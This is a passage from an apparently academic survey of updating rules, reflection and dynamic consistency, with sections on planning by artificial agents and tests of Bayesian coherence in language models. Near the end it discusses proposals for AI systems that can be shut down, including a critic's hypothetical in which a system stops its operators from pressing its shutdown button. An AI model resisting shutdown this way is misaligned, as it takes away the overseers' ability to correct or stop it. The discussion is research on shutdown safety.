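Trying to conditionalize is worse than ignoring who comes in, because a quarter of the time she becomes certain that a stranger is her friend. Under the best plan, when she thinks the person is her friend, she gives that credence 2/3, because she is right two thirds of the time when she thinks so. This plan is the opposite of what an externalist would expect, because she can become certain when the person is a stranger, the case in which her evidence was supposed to be weaker, but not when it is her friend.

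This approach explains, without needing a separate premise, why nobody should plan to be omniscient. In the café, auto-epistemic conditionalization and the omniscience plan prescribe the same credences. Someone who adopted either would be certain of her guess and would often be wrong.

Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, observes that an externalist could object to averaging over the two cases. If the friend comes in and the agent recognizes her, then on Williamson's view the agent knows who it is and can rationally be certain of it. The mistakes she would have made in other cases don't change what she knows in this one. Isaacs and Russell instead weight the two cases by their prior probabilities, whichever case is actual.

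Conditionalization does better in their version of the clock. The hand has twelve possible positions, and the agent's guess is equally likely to be correct, one step too low or one step too high. She can't be sure of following any rule that prescribes different credences for neighbouring positions. A rule she was sure to follow would therefore have to prescribe the same credences for all twelve, and she could never learn from the clock. If she needn't be sure of following her plan, the best plan is to divide her credence equally among the position she guesses and its two neighbours, which amounts to conditionalizing on what Williamson would count as her evidence. Schwarz finds this surprising, because the general result resembles Gallow's rule. That result agrees with conditionalization here only because the three guesses are equally likely. With Gallow's figures, she should give more credence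 to the position she guesses.

Isaacs and Russell also consider someone who can't keep to a planned credence. Her brother is a finalist in a music competition, and 90% of applicants like him who win are admitted to the conservatory. When she aims for a credence of 0.8 or more that he will be admitted, she becomes certain of it, and when she aims for anything between 0.2 and 0.8, she ends up at 0.5. If he wins, certainty has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, so she should aim for 0.8 or more. By the logarithmic measure, certainty in a falsehood has an infinite penalty, so she should aim for something between 0.2 and 0.8. Her best plan depends on the measure of accuracy, whereas the best plans in the café and at the clock are the same by every strictly proper measure.

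### Schultheis's continuity argument

Schultheis keeps the idea that agents have evidence and asks whether fallibility protects externalists from Schoenfield's theorem. Let L(w) be what the agent learns in world w, as before, and let G(w) be her guess about what she learns there. Write g(C, E) for the credences that rule g prescribes for prior C and evidence E, and I(c, w) for the inaccuracy of credences c in world w. The expected inaccuracy of following g is

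Σ (over all w) C(w) × I(g(C, L(w)), w),

while the expected inaccuracy of adopting it, which Schultheis calls its expected actual inaccuracy, is

Σ (over all w) C(w) × I(g(C, G(w)), w).

Schoenfield proved that auto-epistemic conditionalization minimizes the first sum. The two sums are sure to agree only if the agent always guesses correctly, which externalists deny, so the theorem doesn't show that she should adopt auto-epistemic conditionalization. Saying that she must follow the best rule available to her wouldn't help. If a rule is available only when she would succeed in following it if she tried, conditionalization isn't always available either.

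Schultheis then argues that externalists face the dilemma anyway. Consider a rule, which Schultheis calls Accurate Metaconditionalization, that tells an agent who learns E to conditionalize on the claim that she has learned E and guessed correctly. Let x be her prior credence that she will guess correctly. The argument runs as follows:

- If x is 1, adopting a rule is the same as following it, so Schoenfield's theorem applies. Adopting the new rule has a lower expected inaccuracy than adopting conditionalization.
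- As x varies, keep her other credences fixed, conditional on guessing correctly and on guessing incorrectly. The expected inaccuracy of adopting each rule then varies continuously near x = 1.
- So the new rule must still be better for every x close enough to 1.

The new rule simplifies the second step because the credences it prescribes don't depend on x. The proof also assumes that inaccuracy is strictly proper, that it is the sum of the inaccuracies of her separate credences, and that each credence's inaccuracy varies continuously with the credence. Conditional on her guessing correctly, each possible piece of evidence must have positive probability, and so must her learning it. The new rule and conditionalization must also prescribe different credences in some world where she guesses correctly. Schultheis doesn't assume that evidence is always true.

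How close x must be to 1 depends on the agent's other credences. In the hand example, suppose that whenever she has the experience, she is equally likely to identify her evidence correctly whether or not the hand is real. The table gives her expected Brier penalty for the proposition that she has a hand.

| Chance of identifying her evidence | Adopts conditionalization | Adopts Schultheis's rule | Adopts Gallow's rule |
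|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.080 |

Schultheis's rule does better than conditionalization when the chance is above 6/7, or about 0.857. Few people would expect to be that good at telling a real hand from an illusion that feels the same. When the chance is 0.5, her guess gives her no information, and Gallow's rule prescribes a credence of 0.8 whenever she has the experience, as an internalist would.

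The clock is a better case for Schultheis. If the agent's guess is never off by more than one position and her chance of being right exceeds 2/3, then by the Brier score she does better being certain of the position she guesses than dividing her credence among three. Schultheis notes that in some models of the clock any chance above 50% is enough. Someone could easily be this good at reading a dial without ever being able to tell exactly where the hand is.

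Schultheis argues that defending conditionalization only for fallible agents won't help externalists, because any natural class of fallible agents will include some who are confident enough for the argument to apply. It doesn't follow that those agents should adopt Schultheis's rival rule, which isn't always the best plan. In the table, Gallow's rule is at least as good in every row.

But Schultheis doesn't think externalists can simply accept such a rule. If an agent conditionalizes on the claim that she made a certain guess, she has to know what she guessed, and externalists should say that she can be wrong about that too. This objection has less force against Isaacs and Russell. In their models, the guess can be just a device for calculating how likely each credence is in each state, rather than a psychological event about which she has an opinion. Those probabilities already include all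 her mistakes.

### A bad plan but a good disposition

Schultheis and Schoenfield judge plans by what happens when people attempt them. Horowitz argues that conditionalization is also a bad plan if we judge it by what happens when someone carries it out. An agent evaluating a plan for learning E should consider the cases in which she carries it out. She knows that in those cases E is true and she has learned it, which already leads to auto-epistemic conditionalization. She also knows that she has adopted the credences she planned and, if the plan was rational, that they are rational.

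To show why it matters that she has adopted the credences, Horowitz imagines buying a green lizard, a red salamander or a spotted salamander as a pet. She likes other people to be right and can match her choice to what they believe. If you learn that the pet is a salamander and believe that it is red, she will have bought the red one. If you are undecided, she will have tossed a coin to choose.

The natural response to learning that the pet is a salamander is to have credence 0.5 that it is red. But carrying out a plan to do this guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25, whereas carrying out a plan to be certain that it is red guarantees a penalty of zero. You would be right, but only because you had made up your mind without any reason. The same problem arose with the patients whose confidence helps them recover.

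Assuming that her credences are rational causes a different problem. If the pilot evaluates her plan only on the supposition that she will respond rationally, she can ignore the altimeter, because she is supposing that her reasoning is sound. Judging the plan by what would happen if she tried to follow it avoids this result, but it favours suspending judgement over conditionalizing.

Horowitz therefore stops treating conditionalization as something to plan and defends it as a disposition. We can assess a disposition from outside, without asking whether the person who has it would choose it in advance. Suppose Connie and Donnie both think that if the pet is a lizard, it is green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Only Connie's disposition fits what they both thought earlier. Someone who also took into account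 that she had learned this and that her response was rational might be more accurate than Connie, but she would be responding to more than what she had learned. Horowitz thinks conditionalization is a natural place to draw the line between rationality and omniscience.

This explains what is wrong with Donnie's response, but accuracy alone doesn't explain why we should stop at Connie. We stop there because of a view about how much one can ask of a learner, which the original accuracy argument also needed to exclude the omniscience plan. Horowitz's view is close to Zendejas Medina's, but they disagree about which plan people should prefer in advance. Horowitz thinks it is often better to prefer not to conditionalize, and cites Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang's *Bayes Is Back* (2025) for a more complicated argument to the same effect.

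### Ideal agents and fallible ones

Some of these disagreements arise because the authors hold different things fixed. Gallow holds fixed what the agent might learn from experience and how often she confuses one lesson with another. Isaacs and Russell hold fixed only how her beliefs respond to the world, and in some of their models nothing plays the role of evidence. Schultheis fixes both the agent's evidence and her guess in each world, and Horowitz supposes that the agent does as she planned.

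Isaacs and Russell's simple models also assume that the agent makes the same mistakes whichever rule she adopts. Schwarz doubts this, because an agent can conditionalize without guessing which world is actual, and there is no obvious reason why every way of updating should involve the same guess.

Schwarz also distinguishes primary norms of rationality from secondary ones. Secondary norms determine which of the credences the musician's sister can manage is best. All of them are wrong by the primary norm, because she ought to have credence 0.9 after her brother wins. Schwarz doesn't extend this criticism to an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor, since having a poor instrument isn't irrational.

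Zendejas Medina could use this distinction to defend conditionalization. Epistemic admissibility concerns what a rational agent does with what she has learned, and someone who mistakes her evidence and conditionalizes on the wrong proposition has not done what it requires. A less ideal standard applies to what she should plan, given that she is liable to such mistakes. By that standard, the pilot, for example, can be right to suspend judgement even if an ideal reasoner with the same readings would be confident.

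Schultheis would reply that fallibility isn't always a departure from the ideal, because externalists believe that even a perfectly rational and attentive agent can be unsure what her evidence is. This shows that such an agent won't always follow auto-epistemic conditionalization, which would make her certain what her evidence is. But she might still conditionalize on her evidence without first identifying it. Schultheis accepts that updating need not involve a guess, but thinks the reasons for externalism are also reasons to expect people to condition on the wrong proposition sometimes. That is plausible for people, but it is a further claim that an ideal agent would do the same.

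Even an agent who never misapplied conditionalization might not expect it to be the best rule to adopt. In the hand example, her expected penalty would be 0.064. If she instead adopted Schultheis's rule and had a chance x of identifying her evidence whenever she had the experience, her expected penalty would be 0.5(1 − x), which is lower than 0.064 if x is above about 0.87. The appeal to an ideal standard can therefore support conditionalization as the right response to evidence, but it doesn't show that an agent should always adopt it in advance.

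## Sequential decisions by artificial agents

Engineers choose an artificial agent's updating rule before the agent has any evidence, so which rule to adopt in advance is a practical question for them. They also choose how the agent plans. In one standard design, the agent conditionalizes and plans by folding back a decision tree, which finds the best plan only if the agent's later choices will follow that plan.

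### Beliefs as states

Many planning methods represent a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and performs an act. The state and the act together determine the agent's expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent that knows its state and these probabilities can plan without considering how it reached that state.

Often the agent lacks some of this knowledge. A robot may not know which corridor of a building it is in, which makes its problem a partially observable Markov decision process. A trading program may observe its situation fully but not know how likely each act is to succeed, which makes its problem a Bayes-adaptive one. In both cases, the planner treats the agent's credences as part of its state. The robot's "belief state" is a probability distribution over corridors, and the trading program's is the observed situation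 together with a posterior over the unknown probabilities. The agent updates its belief state by conditionalizing on each observation.

Write b for a belief state, r(b, a) for the expected immediate reward of act a, and b′ for the belief state the agent reaches if it does a and observes o. With n choices left, the value of b is

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × Vₙ₋₁(b′)],

where V₀ is zero. This is the Bellman equation. A planner solves it for one remaining choice, then for two, and so on back to the start.

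The equation evaluates each later choice by the credences the agent will have when it makes that choice. The result equals the value of the best whole plan by the agent's present credences, because an agent that conditionalizes and maximizes expected reward is dynamically consistent. The equation also relies on separability, since Vₙ₋₁ depends only on b′ and not on what would have followed a different observation.

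### Trying an unfamiliar option

Suppose an agent has two pulls left on a slot machine with two levers, or "arms", and can choose either arm each time. A success pays 1 and a failure pays nothing. The agent knows that one arm pays 0.55 on average. It has never tried the other, and its prior over that arm's success rate is uniform from 0 to 1.

The unknown arm's chance of succeeding on the first pull is the average of all these rates, 1/2. Successes are more probable at high rates, so after one success the agent's probability density for a rate of θ is 2θ. The average rate is then ∫ 2θ² dθ = 2/3. After a failure the density is 2(1 − θ) and the average rate is 1/3. The possible plans have these values:

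| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Unknown arm, then keep it only after a success | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 |
| Known arm twice | 1.10 |
| Unknown arm, then known arm whatever happens | 1.05 |
| Known arm, then unknown arm | 1.05 |
| Unknown arm twice | 1.00 |
| Unknown arm, then keep it only after a failure | 0.942 |

Trying the unknown arm lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.05. It also gives the agent a 1/2 chance of having a better arm for the second pull, with an advantage of 0.117, for an expected gain of 0.058. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never try the unknown arm. The margin is narrow, and if the known arm's expected reward were above 5/9 (about 0.556), the best plan would be to stay with it.

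After a success, the agent compares 0.667 with 0.55 and keeps the unknown arm. After a failure, it compares 0.333 with 0.55 and goes back to the known one. With either result, it still prefers to do what it planned.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Designers who want to avoid disasters sometimes replace expected reward with a measure of bad outcomes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 1/2, for example, the agent tries to maximize the average of the worst half of its outcomes.

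Suppose a fair coin lands heads and the agent gets 10, or it lands tails and the agent has to choose between 4 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. With α = 1/2, the two plans have these values:

| Plan for tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 5 | 0 |

Before the toss, the tails branch makes up the worst half of all cases, so the agent compares the options' averages over that whole branch and plans to gamble. After tails, it considers only the worst half of the remaining cases, where the gamble yields nothing. It therefore takes the 4, even though it has updated correctly and the payoffs have not changed.

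One repair is to apply the measure at every step to the values the agent has already calculated for the next step. The agent is then consistent and plans from the start to take the 4. By the original measure, this plan is worth 1 less than the best plan. This loss grows with the number of steps, because the caution accumulates. If the agent faces ten successive coin tosses and applies the measure with α = 1/2 at each one, it considers only the worst of 1,024 possible sequences.

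Another repair uses an equivalent formula for the measure. If X is the total reward, its conditional value at risk is

max over z of [z − E(max(z − X, 0)) / α].

For any fixed z, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expected utility. In the coin problem the best z is 10, which gives a total of x a utility of 2x − 10 when x is at most 10. If the agent keeps this threshold after tails, the 4 has a utility of −2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0, so the agent gambles as planned. It needs some extra memory to store z and, in longer problems, the reward it has accumulated. It also gives up separability, since an agent that met the choice after tails as a fresh problem would choose a new threshold and take the 4. This second repair seems right if the designer cares about the total over the whole run, but less suitable if somebody else will judge the agent's safety from each moment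 onwards.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

A planner that is unsure how its environment works may instead guard against the worst model in some set. Suppose a drone with 35 minutes of charge must fly to a warehouse and back. A steady wind of unknown direction will make one leg take 10 minutes and the other 20. The round trip takes 30 minutes in either case, so the drone sets off.

Now suppose the agent's state records only its position and charge, and it reconsiders every model in the set when it reaches the warehouse. If the flight out took 20 minutes, it allows for another 20 on the way back. That is longer than its remaining charge allows, so it decides not to return, even though it would have had the wind behind it.

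The drone's set of models isn't rectangular relative to this state, because no model in the set has a headwind both ways. A designer could add the missing model, and the drone would then be consistent, but it would never leave. Alternatively, the drone could record what it has learned about the wind. That is easy here, but finding the best plan becomes computationally hard when many unknown features of the environment are linked. Better records also don't always help, since the agent that planned to bet on blue but then bet on amber had updated all its priors on everything it had learned.

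### Approximate inference

Exact conditionalization usually requires too much computation for large problems, so artificial agents approximate it. Suppose the agent with two arms saves memory by replacing its uniform prior with two possible rates for the unknown arm, 0.4 and 0.6, each with credence 1/2. The average is still 0.5. But after a success, the agent's credence in the higher rate rises only to 0.6, and the average rate becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This is below 0.55, so the agent goes back to the known arm after a success as well as after a failure.

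If a designer calculated the plan with the full prior and then ran the agent with the compressed one, the agent would try the unknown arm and never use what it learned. Its expected total under the full prior would be 1.05, less than the 1.10 expected from pulling the known arm twice. An agent that used the compressed prior for both planning and acting would be dynamically consistent. It would pull the known arm twice, and its expected total would be less than 0.01 below that of the best plan. Planning with the approximation the agent will later use therefore restores consistency but gives up some useful exploration.

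More accurate inference takes more computation. A third option is to store the plan made with the full prior and follow it without recalculating, much as an updateless agent would. This achieves the full 1.108, but someone must work out a response to every observation in advance, and any mistake in the prior remains in the plan.

Neural networks can learn to approximate Bayesian inference without being programmed to. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains, the predictor with the lowest average error over a range of tasks is the Bayesian one, so training a network to predict well across many tasks pushes it toward Bayesian prediction. This argument concerns average error over tasks like those in training, and the network can still make large errors on other tasks. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real language models only partly pass tests of Bayesian updating.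 For instance, their predictions can change with the order of the examples in a prompt, whereas an agent that treats the examples as independent draws from a fixed process should reach the same posterior in any order.

### Foreseeable drift

Reflection requires that an agent's expected future credence equal its present one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models satisfy it as they reason. They gave six models questions from forecasting sites, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. In most of the analysis, a separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the confidence it expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the equation

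change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error.

If the martingale property holds, M should be zero. A positive M means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low.

When the models wrote out a chain of reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's opinions. At a rate of 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains about 0.03 more at each step than one that starts at 0.5. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of 18 values were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

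Random errors in the confidence scores can't explain the positive values. If the judge scores an initial belief too high by accident, the later change will look too low, which pushes M below zero. The positive values could come from a systematic error, since written arguments often begin tentatively and end with a firm conclusion, and the judge may have scored this change of style as a change of belief.

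The regression is also an imperfect test of reflection, because reflection concerns an average weighted by the agent's own prior, while the regression averages over actual questions. A perfect conditionalizer whose first answers were too cautious would also drift predictably toward greater confidence. If that explained the drift, more drift should go with better forecasts, but He and colleagues found that larger departures from zero went with worse Brier scores in forecasting. They did not establish the same link for the papers. All six models are more than a year old, and the study measured how they respond to their own reasoning, not to new outside evidence.

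### Conditional forecasts

Earlier work tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other at a single time. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic violations of the probability axioms that resembled those of human judges. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended such tests to conditional forecasts. They asked a model logically related questions separately and calculated how much a trader could be sure to win by betting against its answers. They counted a violation when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

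The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the strongest reasoning models, violated four of the ten checks. One set of questions came from forecasting sites and the other from news articles.

| Requirement | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its paraphrase get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| C(P) × C(Q given P) equals C(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
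| C(P) equals the average of C(P given Q) and C(P given not-Q), weighted by C(Q) and C(not-Q) | 47% | 45% |

The last requirement is Reflection for an agent that will learn whether Q is true and plans to conditionalize. o1-mini violated it less often than it gave inconsistent answers to a reworded question. Many of these violations may therefore come from unstable answers rather than from how the model handles conditions. The test also stops before any evidence arrives, so it can't show whether the model would later adopt its conditional forecasts.

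Models that were more coherent on the third requirement nevertheless tended to be more accurate. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for those from news articles. The researchers also built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. This improved the model's results on the checks that the program targeted, but it didn't reliably improve its results on the other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts. As the researchers point out, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks.

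Newer models may be more stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. The frontier results are encouraging about noise, but answering a repeated question consistently is much easier than keeping conditional probabilities consistent with one another.

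### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to external evidence. A model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user with fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user chose. There were only 624 possible users, so the researchers could compare the models with a program that conditionalized exactly from a uniform prior.

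*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that the Bayesian program was right 81% of the time by the last of five rounds. The language models did much worse, and most improved little after the first round. One of them, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, did no better when the researchers gave it 30 rounds or asked it to reason step by step.

They then trained three medium-sized models on 6,240 conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's guess, which was often wrong in early rounds. Both kinds of training helped, but training on the guesses helped more than training on the correct answers. Models trained on the guesses matched the Bayesian program's choices about 80% of the time. They also did better than the original models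 at two tasks that weren't part of the training, recommending hotels and a shopping task with real products.

An assistant learns more from the Bayesian's wrong guesses than from right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet. An assistant that always gives the right answer follows something like the omniscience plan, which no learner can carry out. The Bayesian's guesses depend only on what the assistant has seen.

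The task tests updating but not planning. The model sees the user's choice after every round, whatever it recommends, so it never has to give up reward now to learn something for later, as the agent with two arms does. The researchers also did not ask the models for a plan and check whether they kept to it. The models tested are several generations old, and it is unclear whether larger models, or those trained to reason at length, would benefit in the same way.

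### Stated beliefs and actual choices

A bookmaker can exploit a system only if its actions are incoherent. The system may state incoherent probabilities and still act sensibly, for example if its choices don't depend on them, and it may also ignore excellent probabilities that it has stated.

In the flight task, Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences and worked out which flight those ratings implied. Before training, the models recommended that flight less than half the time, while random choice among the three flights would have matched it a third of the time. Recommendations calculated from the ratings were more accurate than the models' own. A designer could therefore have improved these systems by having the language model estimate the user's preferences and a separate program choose the flight. That works only where someone can specify how preferences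 determine choices, which is hard for ordinary shopping.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma using probes, simple statistical models that estimate a network's beliefs from its internal activity. The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses made the Bayesian choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers then applied the Bayesian decision rule to each version's decoded beliefs. The first version was already choosing about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the second wasn't using all the information in its beliefs. Transplanting beliefs from the first version into the second improved the second's choices, but not to the level of the first. Training on correct answers had therefore produced both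 poorer beliefs and poorer use of them.

These probes don't establish how the models decide. In individual cases, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs didn't predict how close the model's choice probabilities were to the Bayesian ones. Inserting a different prior could shift recommendations, but no single layer or word position accounted for the effect.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studied decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact and found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the beliefs behind models' actions, especially for highly capable models. However, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent's statements can truthfully report the beliefs it acts on even if those beliefs violate the probability axioms. In that case, the incoherence also affects the agent's actions, and correcting only its statements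 would hide the problem.

### Will exploitation make AI systems coherent?

Some writers expect such faults to disappear as AI systems improve, because anyone who noticed them could exploit them. Stephen Omohundro gave a version of this argument in 2008. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines it in detail, and a summary by Riley Harris divides it into three claims:

- AI systems will avoid exploitation.
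- Avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize expected utility.

Bales rejects all three but thinks that the way the argument fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

AI systems probably won't avoid every kind of exploitation, because training and competition penalize only the losses that systems actually suffer. A system with Allais preferences loses nothing if no trader offers it the sequence of tickets that would exploit it. Coherence might still spread from the cases that training covers to the rest, but experiments on language models give mixed evidence. Adjusting a forecaster's answers on one check didn't improve its results on the others, though that program left the underlying model unchanged. Bayesian teaching did change the model, and its benefits carried over from flights to shopping.

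An agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. The trader at Raiffa's urn makes a sure profit from a naive agent, but not from a sophisticated or resolute agent with the same preferences.

Elliott Thornley makes the point more generally in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Papers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies worse than some available alternative, unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Some defenders answer that this sets too strict a definition of a coherence theorem, and that the term covers any result that derives some form of coherence from avoiding some form of self-defeating behaviour. Hammond's derivation of independence might count in this looser sense, but it assumes separability, so it can't show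 that an agent that rejects separability will defeat itself.

The dispute has centred on agents that leave some options unranked. For example, a mule might be unable to compare hay with water but prefer hay and a carrot to hay alone. If it has the hay and the carrot and someone offers water for them, it may accept, since it prefers neither option. If someone then offers hay for the water, it may accept again. It has then lost a carrot through two exchanges that its preferences allowed. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

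Sami Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with incomplete preferences need not make a series of exchanges that leaves them worse off, because their preferences permit the exchanges without requiring them. Petersen proposes that an agent choose among the plans it finds acceptable now, but never pick one that was worse than another plan available to it earlier. A mule that has traded hay and a carrot for water would then refuse an offer to swap the water for the hay alone, because it could have kept both the hay and the carrot. Refusing doesn't require the mule to choose something it likes less, since it doesn't prefer hay to water.

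Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule avoid dominated plans, whether they are naive, resolute or sophisticated. For naive agents in uncertain situations, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it, a condition that fails in Parfit's hitchhiker case. The rule also violates separability, because it makes permissible choices depend on past options as well as present ones. A mule that was given the water at the start may exchange it for hay, but this mule may not, although both now face the same options. This departs less from separability than the resolute agent's choice at the urn does, because history affects the mule's choice only between options it can't rank.

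Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that people can shut down. If a system has no preference between being shut down sooner and later, it has no reason to spend resources on pressing or protecting its shutdown button. Petersen's result supports this proposal by showing that such a system need not be incompetent.

A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that once a system following the rule has selected a plan, it will act as if its preferences were complete. It might pick a plan in which the shutdown button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since a mule that takes water today may take hay tomorrow. Petersen also shows that repeated choices fill in missing preferences only if new options appear, and then only to a limited extent. These replies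 answer the claim about preferences, but not the operators' concern about what the system does while carrying out its plan. Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences alone don't make a system safe to shut down, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to make it safe.

Even if a system did maximize expected utility, we could predict little about what it will do without knowing its credences and what it values. As with Hammond's consequences, we would also need to limit what counts as an outcome, for example to money or the final state of the world. The threat of exploitation doesn't supply that limit, because a system that values something else more than money can lose money to a trader without being worse off by its own utilities.
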